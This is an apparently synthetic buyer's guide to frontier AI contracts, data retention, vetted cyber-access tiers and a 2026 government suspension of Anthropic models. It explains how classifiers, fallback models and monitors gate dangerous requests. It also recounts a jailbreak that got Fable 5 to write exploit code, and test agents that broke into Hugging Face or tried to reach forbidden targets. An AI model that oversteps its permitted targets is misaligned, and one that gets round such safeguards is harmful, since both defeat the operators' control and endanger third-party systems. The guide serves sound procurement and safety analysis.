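# Assessing AI Vendors Before Purchase: Access, Usage, Monitoring and Audit Terms

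## What an organisation buys when it buys frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, sell access to their models as a service. The customer sends text, images or files over the internet to a model running in a data centre and receives a reply. Some organisations pay for seats in a chat application that staff open in a browser. Others connect their own software to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, and usually pay by the amount of text sent and received.

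Because the model stays on somebody else's machines, the buyer depends on decisions that other organisations make after the sale. They can refuse a request, keep a copy of it, change the model or close the account. Several documents, which a buyer can accept with one click, determine how far they may do so and what they owe the customer when they do.

### The path of one request

A hospital might use Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, in records software that drafts discharge letters. It buys the model through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from several developers.

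When a doctor asks for a draft, the records software combines the patient's notes with an instruction to form the prompt. At this stage, only the hospital and, if it runs the software, the software's supplier can see the prompt or hold it back. The hospital can log every prompt, remove names before any data leaves the building, or bar some staff from using the feature.

The prompt then goes out with a credential that ties it to the hospital's AWS account, and the hospital can revoke that credential. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company emails questions about suspected misuse to the address on the account, and it may suspend the account of a customer who breaks the rules or does not reply. The hospital could therefore lose the service if nobody reads email sent to that address.

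AWS also runs the machines. For Fable 5 and 5.1, it stores all prompts and replies for up to 30 days by default and checks them automatically for abuse. AWS staff may read anything flagged by a classifier (a program that scores text for signs of misuse). AWS does not share the stored text with Anthropic. For Bedrock in general, AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting that lets customers control storage. Customers set it separately for each AWS region, so a hospital that changes it in one region leaves the others unchanged.

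Who holds these records has changed, so a hospital that asked where its patients' notes end up would have got different answers in May, June and December 2026. With earlier Claude models on Bedrock, prompts stayed inside AWS. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), customers who wanted Fable 5 in June had to switch on a mode that sent prompts and replies to Anthropic for 30 days' storage and human review. AWS stated the same condition in its launch announcement. It has since dropped the sharing but kept the storage.

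The current documents are not entirely consistent either. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* still provide for Anthropic to process data from its most capable models when a customer uses them through a cloud company. Anthropic may be reserving a right it does not currently use on Bedrock, but a hospital should get written confirmation of that from both companies.

The request then passes through Anthropic's safety filters. Anthropic classes Fable 5.1 as a Covered Model, its term for a model whose capabilities bring special rules on retention, monitoring and access. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that real-time classifiers apply to all traffic to these models, even when the customer has an arrangement that no data will be stored. A classifier can block the request. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it, because Anthropic trains its models to turn down some requests.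 The reply goes back through the same layers, and AWS stores it along with the prompt. The hospital decides whether a human checks the letter before it reaches the patient, because Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for judging whether an output suits its purpose.

Patient data adds a legal layer that does not always match the technical one. US health-privacy law, known as HIPAA, requires a hospital to sign a business associate agreement (BAA) with a supplier that handles patient records for it. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* sets out what happens when a hospital buys directly:

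- Through a special "HIPAA-ready" API, the hospital can use Fable and the BAA applies, although Anthropic excludes some API features from it.
- Through the ordinary API with standard storage, Fable will still answer, but the BAA does not cover the traffic.
- Through the ordinary API with zero data retention (ZDR), under which the vendor does not store prompts and outputs after processing, the BAA applies but a request to Fable normally returns an error.

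The middle case is the dangerous one because the doctor gets no technical warning. None of these options helps the hospital in the example, because Anthropic's BAA does not cover purchases through a cloud company. That hospital has to seek coverage from AWS.

### The documents that make up the deal

No single contract governs that path. Anthropic lists its documents on a legal index page with a line on what each is for, and OpenAI does the same in its *Terms & policies*. The two sets match fairly well, though the names differ a little.

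| Document | What it settles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial terms | The right to use the service, fees, liability, how the deal ends | Commercial Terms of Service | Services Agreement |
| Usage policy | Prohibited uses and extra conditions for risky ones | Usage Policy | Usage Policies |
| Data processing agreement | How the vendor handles personal data for the customer | Data Processing Addendum | Data Processing Addendum |
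| Service level agreement | Promised uptime and the remedy for missing it | None in the commercial terms | None in the May 2025 commercial terms |
| Model- or service-specific rules | Exceptions and additions for particular products | Service Specific Terms, Covered Models page | Service terms |
| Order form | What the customer bought, for how long, at what price | Not part of the published set | Order Form, signed or on a web page |

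The commercial terms are the main contract and incorporate the other documents by reference. Anthropic lets the customer build the service into its own products, gives it ownership of the outputs and agrees not to train models on the customer's content. In return, the customer accepts the usage policy, list of supported countries and service-specific rules that Anthropic publishes. Anthropic can change the main terms by posting a new version, which normally takes effect after 30 days. Customers can sign up for email notice of these changes, and someone in the hospital's legal department should do so.

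Data processing agreements cover only personal data. In the version of its agreement that took effect on 1 January 2026, OpenAI (2025) undertakes to act as a "data processor", meaning that it handles personal data on the customer's instructions. The customer's settings count as instructions, so an administrator who changes a retention period is giving a legally significant instruction. A confidential merger plan with no personal data in it falls outside the agreement and is protected by the confidentiality clause in the main contract.

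A service level agreement is a promise about uptime, usually with a credit on the bill when the vendor falls short. Anthropic's commercial terms provide the service "as available", and its *Service tiers* describes the default as best effort. Anthropic used to sell a Priority Tier with a target of 99.5 per cent uptime, which would still allow almost 44 hours of downtime a year. It now honours only existing commitments, which do not cover Fable 5.1. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, replaced in January 2026, includes a warranty that the service will match its documentation, but it gives no uptime figure. A hospital that needs a committed uptime figure has to negotiate one or find it in its cloud contract.

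Model-specific rules deserve more attention than they usually get because they can override terms the customer has already negotiated. As of 9 November 2026, Anthropic's list of Covered Models comprised versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Only approved partners can use Mythos, an example of the vetted access discussed in the next section. Anthropic's Service Specific Terms allow it to store and review data from Covered Models regardless of any retention commitments it has made to the customer elsewhere. A customer with a zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement can therefore lose its benefit by upgrading to one of these models. For now, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable with ZDR for internal business applications, but it can change or withdraw that arrangement.

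OpenAI organises its equivalent terms by product. Its *Service terms* (2026), for instance, forbid customers from using ChatGPT for Healthcare to analyse medical images or ECG traces.

Of the contract documents, the order form matters most to a buyer with some bargaining power. Under the May 2025 agreement, it sets the length of the deal, the renewal terms and any minimum spend, and it prevails over the other documents where they conflict. An order form signed by both sides also protects the customer from most later changes to OpenAI's terms and policies. A web page on which the customer ticks a box also counts as an order form, but it does not give this protection. OpenAI states that any conditions the customer prints on its own purchase order have no effect.

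### Three ways to buy

A customer who buys directly from the vendor has only one contract, with the vendor, so it is clear whom to contact when something goes wrong. Anthropic's customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK contract with its Irish subsidiary, and all others contract with the American parent.

Buying through a cloud company adds a second contract and a second set of rules. As early as March 2024, Anthropic (2024) had customers on Google's cloud enter a separate agreement with Anthropic. Its Service Specific Terms now require such customers to follow the cloud company's policies as well as Anthropic's, and Anthropic accepts no responsibility for the cloud platform. The cloud company does not always decide which customers can use which models. Microsoft notes that access on its platform to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, is solely at Anthropic's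 discretion.

The company that sells access to a model is also not always the one that runs it. According to Anthropic's *Feature availability*, Google operates Claude on Google's cloud, while Anthropic operates it on Microsoft's. Amazon offers both arrangements. AWS hosts the model on Bedrock, but with Claude Platform on AWS, the customer buys through Amazon's marketplace and its requests go to Anthropic. Two hospitals could therefore both buy Claude from Amazon and send their patient data to different companies. Organisations that buy Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, directly from Anthropic also get central settings and a usage dashboard for administrators, which are missing on all the cloud routes.

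Many organisations will get frontier AI by a third route, as part of a product they already use. The customer's contract is then with the software firm, and it may have no relationship with the AI vendor, but the vendor's terms can still create obligations for it. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause, found in three software agreements, that binds the customer to the most current version of Anthropic's commercial terms. Lawyers call this flow-down, where an obligation in one contract is passed to the next party in the chain. ClickHouse's *Applicable model developer terms* likewise require the database company's customers to comply with each model developer's rules, even though the models normally run on Amazon's Bedrock service. The software firm Knack (2026) lists policies from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft for its AI support features,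 and has a separate entry for its health-data environment.

An organisation that uses an AI model through another company's product does not easily gain rights against the model's developer. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement rules out any claim by third parties, which would include a hospital that uses OpenAI's models this way. The hospital may also be unable to read the contract it depends on. When ServiceNow, a large seller of workplace software, signed a three-year deal with OpenAI in January 2026, the companies did not disclose the terms, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026).

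Anthropic's commercial terms also allow Anthropic to suspend a customer's whole service if any one of that customer's users breaks the rules. On the third route, the customer is the software firm, so a hospital could lose its AI feature because another client of the same firm broke the rules.

### Installed software and open-weight models

Most procurement departments learned their trade on software they installed on their own servers. Such software normally keeps working if the seller closes down or falls out with the customer, though some sellers keep partial control through an online licence check. The seller need not see what staff type into it, and the customer decides when to install the next version. A seller who thinks the customer has broken the licence has to complain and eventually sue, whereas an AI vendor can simply stop serving the customer's requests.

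OpenAI's Service terms let customers install certain software packages on their own systems, but only to connect to OpenAI's services or for use with them. OpenAI can end the licence by written notice, and the customer must then delete every copy.

An open-weight model is much closer to installed software. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers set during training that make the model work, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. If the hospital does this, requests stay on its own network. Nobody outside reads or blocks its prompts, and nobody can retire the version it uses. The licence may still set conditions, but the developer can't enforce them by cutting off access. The hospital has to find the hardware, build its own safety filters and secure the system, and it may have to accept a weaker model.

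Renting a cloud company's machines to run an open-weight model falls somewhere in between. On Bedrock, AWS keeps flagged traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days. It exempts gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, from this retention but can still suspend the customer's account.

### Four questions for the buyer

Under its standard terms, Anthropic can end a customer's contract without cause on 30 days' notice, or immediately if it reasonably believes the law forbids it to serve that customer. It can also suspend the service if complying with the law would make it materially more expensive to provide.

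It can be hard for a hospital to tell which uses a vendor permits. OpenAI states that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Using them to write a discharge letter is probably acceptable, but using them to suggest what is wrong with the patient probably is not.

**Who monitors us?** The answer depends largely on the purchase route and the choice of model, so the hospital has to ask again whenever either changes.

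A customer can usually check less about an AI vendor than the vendor can check about the customer. OpenAI, for example, lets customers inspect its handling of personal data where data protection law requires it, at most once a year and at the customer's expense. Where the law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of its auditors' reports instead.

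## Staged deployment: when customers' promises replace technical restrictions

Staged deployment means releasing a model to some users, or with some abilities, before others, and widening access as evidence accumulates. Anthropic and OpenAI both release their strongest models this way, mainly because those models have become very good at breaking into computer systems. The public gets a version that blocks the dangerous work. Under vetted access, the vendor checks a customer's identity and purpose and can then provide a version that blocks less. In return, the customer makes promises about who will use the model and for what.

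### From a blocked ability to a vetted customer

The process begins with tests before release. OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical rating for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

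The vendor then blocks public access to the ability with technical safeguards, which are controls built into the model or the service around it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards for Astra, a model released in September 2026. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. A fast classifier flags messages about hacking or dangerous biology for a second model, which decides whether to block the reply. For higher-risk uses, further classifiers monitor Astra's internal activity and can pause a reply halfway through. Vendors sometimes switch to a weaker model instead of refusing. With GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from early 2026, OpenAI sent high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*.

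These controls also hinder security professionals, so the vendor relaxes them for customers it has vetted. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example. OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 to write a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary version refused and offered to write a scanner that would detect the flaw. The version for vetted customers wrote the exploit. OpenAI then asked for a test of the exploit on a live website. The vetted version refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, built the attack tool and used it to break into a test server.

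That second request doesn't prove that the customer owns the website. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, so it isn't much more capable than GPT-5.5. The versions differ mainly in how far OpenAI trusts the person asking.

That trust rests on institutional commitments, which are promises an organisation makes about its conduct, backed by contract, law, supervision or reputation. Individual applicants have to pass an identity check that includes their government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A company may have to describe its security team, the defensive work it plans and the account it will use. Under OpenAI's conditions, the company's staff may test only systems that the company owns or has permission to test, and the company may not resell the access or build it into anything its own customers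 use. The extra abilities stay off until an administrator turns them on for approved people or projects. OpenAI keeps monitoring the account and can restrict, suspend or ban a customer who breaks the rules.

In *Structured Access* (2022), the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed that developers keep models on their own machines and let people use them through a cloud service, instead of publishing them openly. Developers could then restrict harmful uses and stop users from modifying the model to get around the restrictions. Vetted access uses the same arrangement to apply different restrictions to different customers.

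### Project Glasswing and the split between Fable and Mythos

Anthropic began by withholding a whole model from general release. By April 2026, its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic feared what would happen if such abilities spread. It gave the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme to secure critical software. The launch partners included AWS, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations also received access.

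On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, from industries that included power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet its security requirements before getting access. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. By then, the original members had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. By Anthropic's count, they did a great deal of the work they had signed up for, but the figure doesn't rule out other uses of the model.

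In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards needed to release such a model to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards it called robust enough. This may be because Anthropic wanted filters that were both strong and precise, but launched Fable 5 with strong ones that sometimes caught harmless requests.

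Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on the same day and share one underlying model. On Fable, classifiers look for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When they find one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and Anthropic informs the user. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos but initially limited access to Glasswing members. It also planned a programme for selected life-science researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

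Anthropic reported that the fallback occurred in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and that in all other sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. This average could mislead a hospital, because at launch Fable handed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. A hospital might have paid for Fable and received many of its answers from a weaker model. Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the company said that medical or biology questions would trigger 85 per cent fewer interventions and that some users could see roughly 60 per cent fewer on cybersecurity. A hospital can measure its own fallback rate by running a few hundred of its typical requests and counting the fallbacks.

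Anthropic decides which models become Covered Models, and Fable and Mythos both are. It looks for capabilities that are a substantial step up from earlier models and would create elevated risk if misused. Its published definition lists software engineering, scientific reasoning and cybersecurity as examples but gives no numerical threshold. When Anthropic adds a model to its public list, the special rules, including 30-day retention by default, take effect on every platform that offers it.

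A customer who accepts Fable's filters therefore still comes under the institutional rules. Anthropic's reason is that some misuse shows up only across many requests, so a filter that checks one request at a time would miss it.

Vetted customers have no special protection if a government intervenes. The suspension the US government ordered in June covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

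OpenAI started with a widely available model and let some customers past its filters. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to face fewer obstacles in security work, and a limited set of organisations could get more permissive models.

On 14 April, OpenAI added further tiers and said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer requests and could examine compiled software for flaws without its source code. OpenAI also gave it to the US and UK government institutes that test AI models, so that they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI warned that zero data retention might not be available to customers of permissive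 models, especially those who came through another company's platform, because OpenAI might know less about who they were and what they were doing.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's programme, which was admitting only about 40 organisations at the time. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and preferred objective checks that it could automate.

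In May, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. In August it reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most security teams and Daybreak Red for advanced work such as developing exploits.

Each tier loosens a different control. For Blue customers, OpenAI removed the filters around its ordinary model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refused what it had been trained to refuse. Red customers got a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested the models on a set of requests for advanced techniques, such as getting past a login or combining several exploits into one attack. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent.

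On that test, Blue customers were hardly better off than the public. Blue matters much more for routine defensive work. Security teams often need a proof of concept, a small working exploit that shows whether a flaw is real. According to Astra's system card, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5 per cent of such tasks under normal safeguards and 90 per cent with Blue.

OpenAI has since added another level within Red. Customers who want GPT-6 Cyber need separate approval and must send requests from approved network addresses. Individuals can't currently apply for Red, though a few have access as exceptions. OpenAI has become more selective at its highest access levels while Anthropic has admitted more organisations, so the contrast Axios drew in April is now less sharp.

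### GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Irregular, an outside security lab, gave it 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so the rating seems to rest largely on OpenAI's testing. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

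The general release was quick once it began. On 3 September, OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and API developers "in the coming days", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Microsoft started with a limited access programme on its own cloud. Amazon's customers could use Astra from 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

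OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* states that enterprise access is off by default at launch. The owner of a ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu workspace has to enable Astra for everyone or for particular roles, even if the workspace had already signed up for early access to new models. OpenAI also warns that a role that allows Astra can override another that forbids it, so an administrator who wants to keep Astra from some staff has to check every role they hold.

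OpenAI kept the advanced cyber abilities back for much longer. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version would help with defensive tasks such as secure code review but block the creation of exploits. OpenAI planned to give the blocked abilities first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue customers. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra's completion rate with Daybreak Blue rose from 2.4 to 92 per cent on proof-of-concept exploits, and from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent on red-teaming, in which a security team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses.

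At the end of November, almost three months after the launch, most Blue customers still could not use Astra in this way. OpenAI kept Astra's standard safeguards in place under Blue and suggested GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models, for work that needed fewer refusals. Blue users could get reduced refusals on Astra only if their organisation also had Red approval. For reduced refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, they needed Red itself.

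A buyer who sees a high completion rate should ask which customers can get that version, and on which platform. For Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue and GPT-5.6-Cyber under Red, so a hospital that buys through Amazon may get a model one generation behind the newest. Negotiating over price won't solve this, because OpenAI states that no contract or purchase by itself guarantees Daybreak access.

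### What the tiers remove and what they demand

The OpenAI rows below describe the position at the end of November 2026. The row on biology follows Anthropic's June announcement.

| Tier | Technical restrictions removed | Institutional demands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | None; a fallback model handles blocked topics | Usage policy and Covered Model rules |
| Claude Mythos, through Project Glasswing | Cybersecurity safeguards | Selection by Anthropic, security requirements, Covered Model rules |
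| Anthropic's biology programme | Biology and chemistry safeguards | Selection by Anthropic from life-science organisations, Covered Model rules |
| OpenAI standard access | None | Usage policies |
| Daybreak Blue | Some refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and several earlier models | Approval and authorised internal security work only; individuals also need an identity check, a paid plan and a hardware security key |
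| Daybreak Red | Some refusals on Astra; access to GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approval as a business or enterprise; authorised internal security work only |
| GPT-6 Cyber, within Red | Some refusals on a newer specialised model | Separate approval, listed network addresses, and extra safety processing for customers with zero data retention |

Customers also take on engineering work, because a model with fewer safeguards can cause damage nobody asked for. During a test earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later built a test based on that incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never tried to.

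Checking a customer's identity does not reduce this risk. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments, away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and to monitor what the agent does. A hospital would have to keep the agent off the network that carries patient records, and would need staff who know how to do that.

### Why it helps to know the customer

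OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justified the programme with the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A developer might send this before releasing a product, but so might a thief who has stolen the code and wants to attack its users. However good a filter is, it can't distinguish the two from those words alone, so it either obstructs the developer or helps the thief.

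Vetting reduces the share of customers who mean harm. In an invented example, 10,000 people want to make such requests and 100 of them mean harm. If vetting admits 90 per cent of the honest applicants and 5 per cent of the dishonest ones, 8,910 honest people and 5 dishonest ones get in. The share falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,800, so the vendor can reasonably answer requests that it would refuse from the public. But those five people now have a model with fewer restrictions, and they are probably among the more determined of the hundred.

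The argument is less convincing when the vendor can see more than one request. Someone who asks for a flaw, then for a way past the login, then for a way to hide the traces has revealed a good deal about their intent. OpenAI monitors whole conversations, and reviews even more context for users it considers high risk. Some requests are also suspicious no matter who sends them. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI continued to block credential theft and malware deployment even for customers with trusted access.

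Identity is also only a rough guide to purpose. A passport doesn't show whether its holder has permission to attack a particular website, and OpenAI relies heavily on the customer's word for that. It acknowledged this gap in May, writing that wider access would require more confidence about which systems customers were targeting and whether the work was authorised.

Anthropic also makes an argument about timing. In June it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without adequate safeguards. If that is right, withholding Mythos from the public gives defenders a few months' head start, which is most useful if they use it to fix software. This is a good reason to give defenders early access, but it doesn't settle who should count as a defender.

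### Where vetting falls short

Vetting fails when the wrong person uses an approved account. OpenAI's list of threats for Astra includes stolen trusted accounts and use outside the approved scope. Hardware keys and lists of approved addresses make theft harder, but they don't stop a disgruntled employee who has a genuine key and works from an approved address. The vendor must then rely on monitoring to distinguish authorised tests from attacks, which is much the same problem that vetting was supposed to solve. Monitoring is somewhat easier once the customer has declared a purpose, because the vendor can look for activity that doesn't fit it, such as a hospital's account probing a bank.

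The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised and told their owners to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

*"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes the opposite problem. Anthropic's verification programme had accepted a security researcher at once, but OpenAI's turned the same person down even though the identity check had succeeded, and OpenAI's support staff said they could do nothing. A single complaint is little evidence of how often this happens, but OpenAI's guidance confirms that support staff can't override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. A hospital should therefore get approval before scheduling a security project that depends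 on it.

Another complaint is that vetted access favours large firms. Glasswing's launch partners included several of the world's biggest companies, and a programme that looks for software on which 100 million people depend will tend to pick such companies. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. But large firms and open-source projects maintain the software that everyone else runs, so a small hospital benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows. The hospital gets much less help with the programs its own staff have written to connect records systems. Daybreak Blue, which accepts individuals, is more useful for those programs. Anthropic itself thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, far more than the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing in June.

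For a buyer, the most important objection to relying on customers' promises is that they are harder to test than filters. Outsiders can attack a filter and count how often it fails. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless ones. Anthropic paid outsiders to search Fable 5 for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the filters across many different requests. They found none in over 1,000 hours, although the UK government's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

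OpenAI's description of its trusted access programmes in the Astra system card doesn't give the share of unsuitable applicants who get through, or the number of approved customers caught breaking the rules. OpenAI could measure the first by submitting fake applications. Without such figures, a buyer has to take the quality of the vetting on trust. The published results for filters are also of limited use to a customer for whom the vendor has relaxed those filters.

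Customers' promises have only partly replaced technical safeguards. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed only 3.5 per cent of the advanced attack requests in OpenAI's test. OpenAI also still monitors vetted customers and blocks the highest-risk categories for them. Promises come closest to replacing technical safeguards in Daybreak Red, where GPT-5.6-Cyber had a 95 per cent completion rate.

OpenAI also tightens restrictions on particular accounts, including those of customers who never apply for vetted access. If OpenAI rates an account as higher risk, Astra refuses most of the ambiguous security requests it would normally answer. A software firm that serves many hospitals through one OpenAI account can attach an end-user identifier to each request, which lets OpenAI act against one person without affecting the others. A hospital that buys AI as part of another company's product should ask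 whether the supplier does this.

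## How access is lost: government orders, ownership changes, withheld releases and outages

A customer can lose access to a model even if it pays on time and follows the usage policy. In June 2026, US government action against two Anthropic models cut off every customer's access to them within hours. In August, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw from a popular programming tool because another company had bought the tool. In September, OpenAI shelved a model that customers had expected in October. Technical faults also interrupt service, but usually for much less time.

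A buyer can compare these cases by who caused the loss, how much notice customers got and how long it lasted. The cause determines who can undo the loss. A hospital can appeal to a vendor that has suspended its account by mistake, but no vendor can waive a government order. Notice matters because a hospital may need weeks to test another model on its discharge letters, so an hour's warning is hardly better than none. The hospital can type the letters by hand if the loss is likely to be short, but otherwise it has to switch to another model.

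### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, it received a US export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government cited national security and ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

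CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order targeting foreign-national* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. As Anthropic described the order, an American nurse in Ohio could lawfully have kept using Fable, but Anthropic had no way to distinguish her from a Canadian colleague. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time. When a hospital's software sends a request, the credential identifies the organisation, but not the individual user or their citizenship. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone.

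If the government had banned use in certain countries, Anthropic could probably have complied by blocking traffic from them, but it could not have blocked foreigners living in the United States that way.

All of Anthropic's other models stayed available. A hospital using Claude Opus 4.8 would have been unaffected, and one using Fable could have switched to Opus that evening if its software allowed it. Fable had also been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have built anything important on it. The same order would do much more harm if it applied to a model that hospitals had used for a year.

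The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. A customer with good nationality records might be able to persuade a vendor to keep serving its American staff during a future order, though that would be of limited use to a hospital with many foreign doctors.

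*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the June order was the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, but that restriction applied only to the Defense Department and its partners.

### Two accounts of the same flaw

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

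*White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models following abrupt export* (Wheatley, 2026) gives the fullest account of the government's side, drawing on officials' statements and Wall Street Journal reporting. According to the Journal, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally called the Treasury Secretary and other officials to tell them what his researchers had obtained. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that the White House had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined. If Sacks is right, the government issued the order only after seeking a voluntary fix.

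Officials may also have known about the UK AI Security Institute's brief test of Fable 5. Researchers got malicious answers from the model within a few hours, and with two more days' work they sometimes got it to carry out several harmful steps in a row. It is not clear whether the test influenced the order.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its statement that evening, it described the vulnerabilities as few, minor and previously known, and said other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It added that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested a range of models on the one exploit the Amazon researchers had obtained, and all of them could reproduce it, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. It argued that if governments recalled models over flaws like this, no developer could release a new one. Anthropic thinks the government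 should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

These accounts agree that the researchers got past the safeguards, but disagree about whether this would have helped an attacker. Anthropic's tests are fairly strong evidence that it would not have. If a much weaker model can write the same exploit, withdrawing Fable does little to keep it from attackers. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. The tests also cover only what one group of researchers found, and officials may have worried about what others would find next.

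Customers lost access to the model regardless of which side was right. Some had bought Fable through Amazon, which had reported the flaw that led to the loss of access.

### The return, and its conditions

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved restoring Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The group numbered more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The foreign members of Project Glasswing and all Fable users had to wait longer.

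The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable on its own platforms the next day, about 18 days after the suspension. Customers who bought it through cloud companies (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), including any hospitals, lost access at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers but got it back somewhat later.

Fable also came back with tighter filters. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. On several subscription plans, Anthropic at first let customers use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable and planned to charge for the model separately after a week. It later postponed the separate charge.

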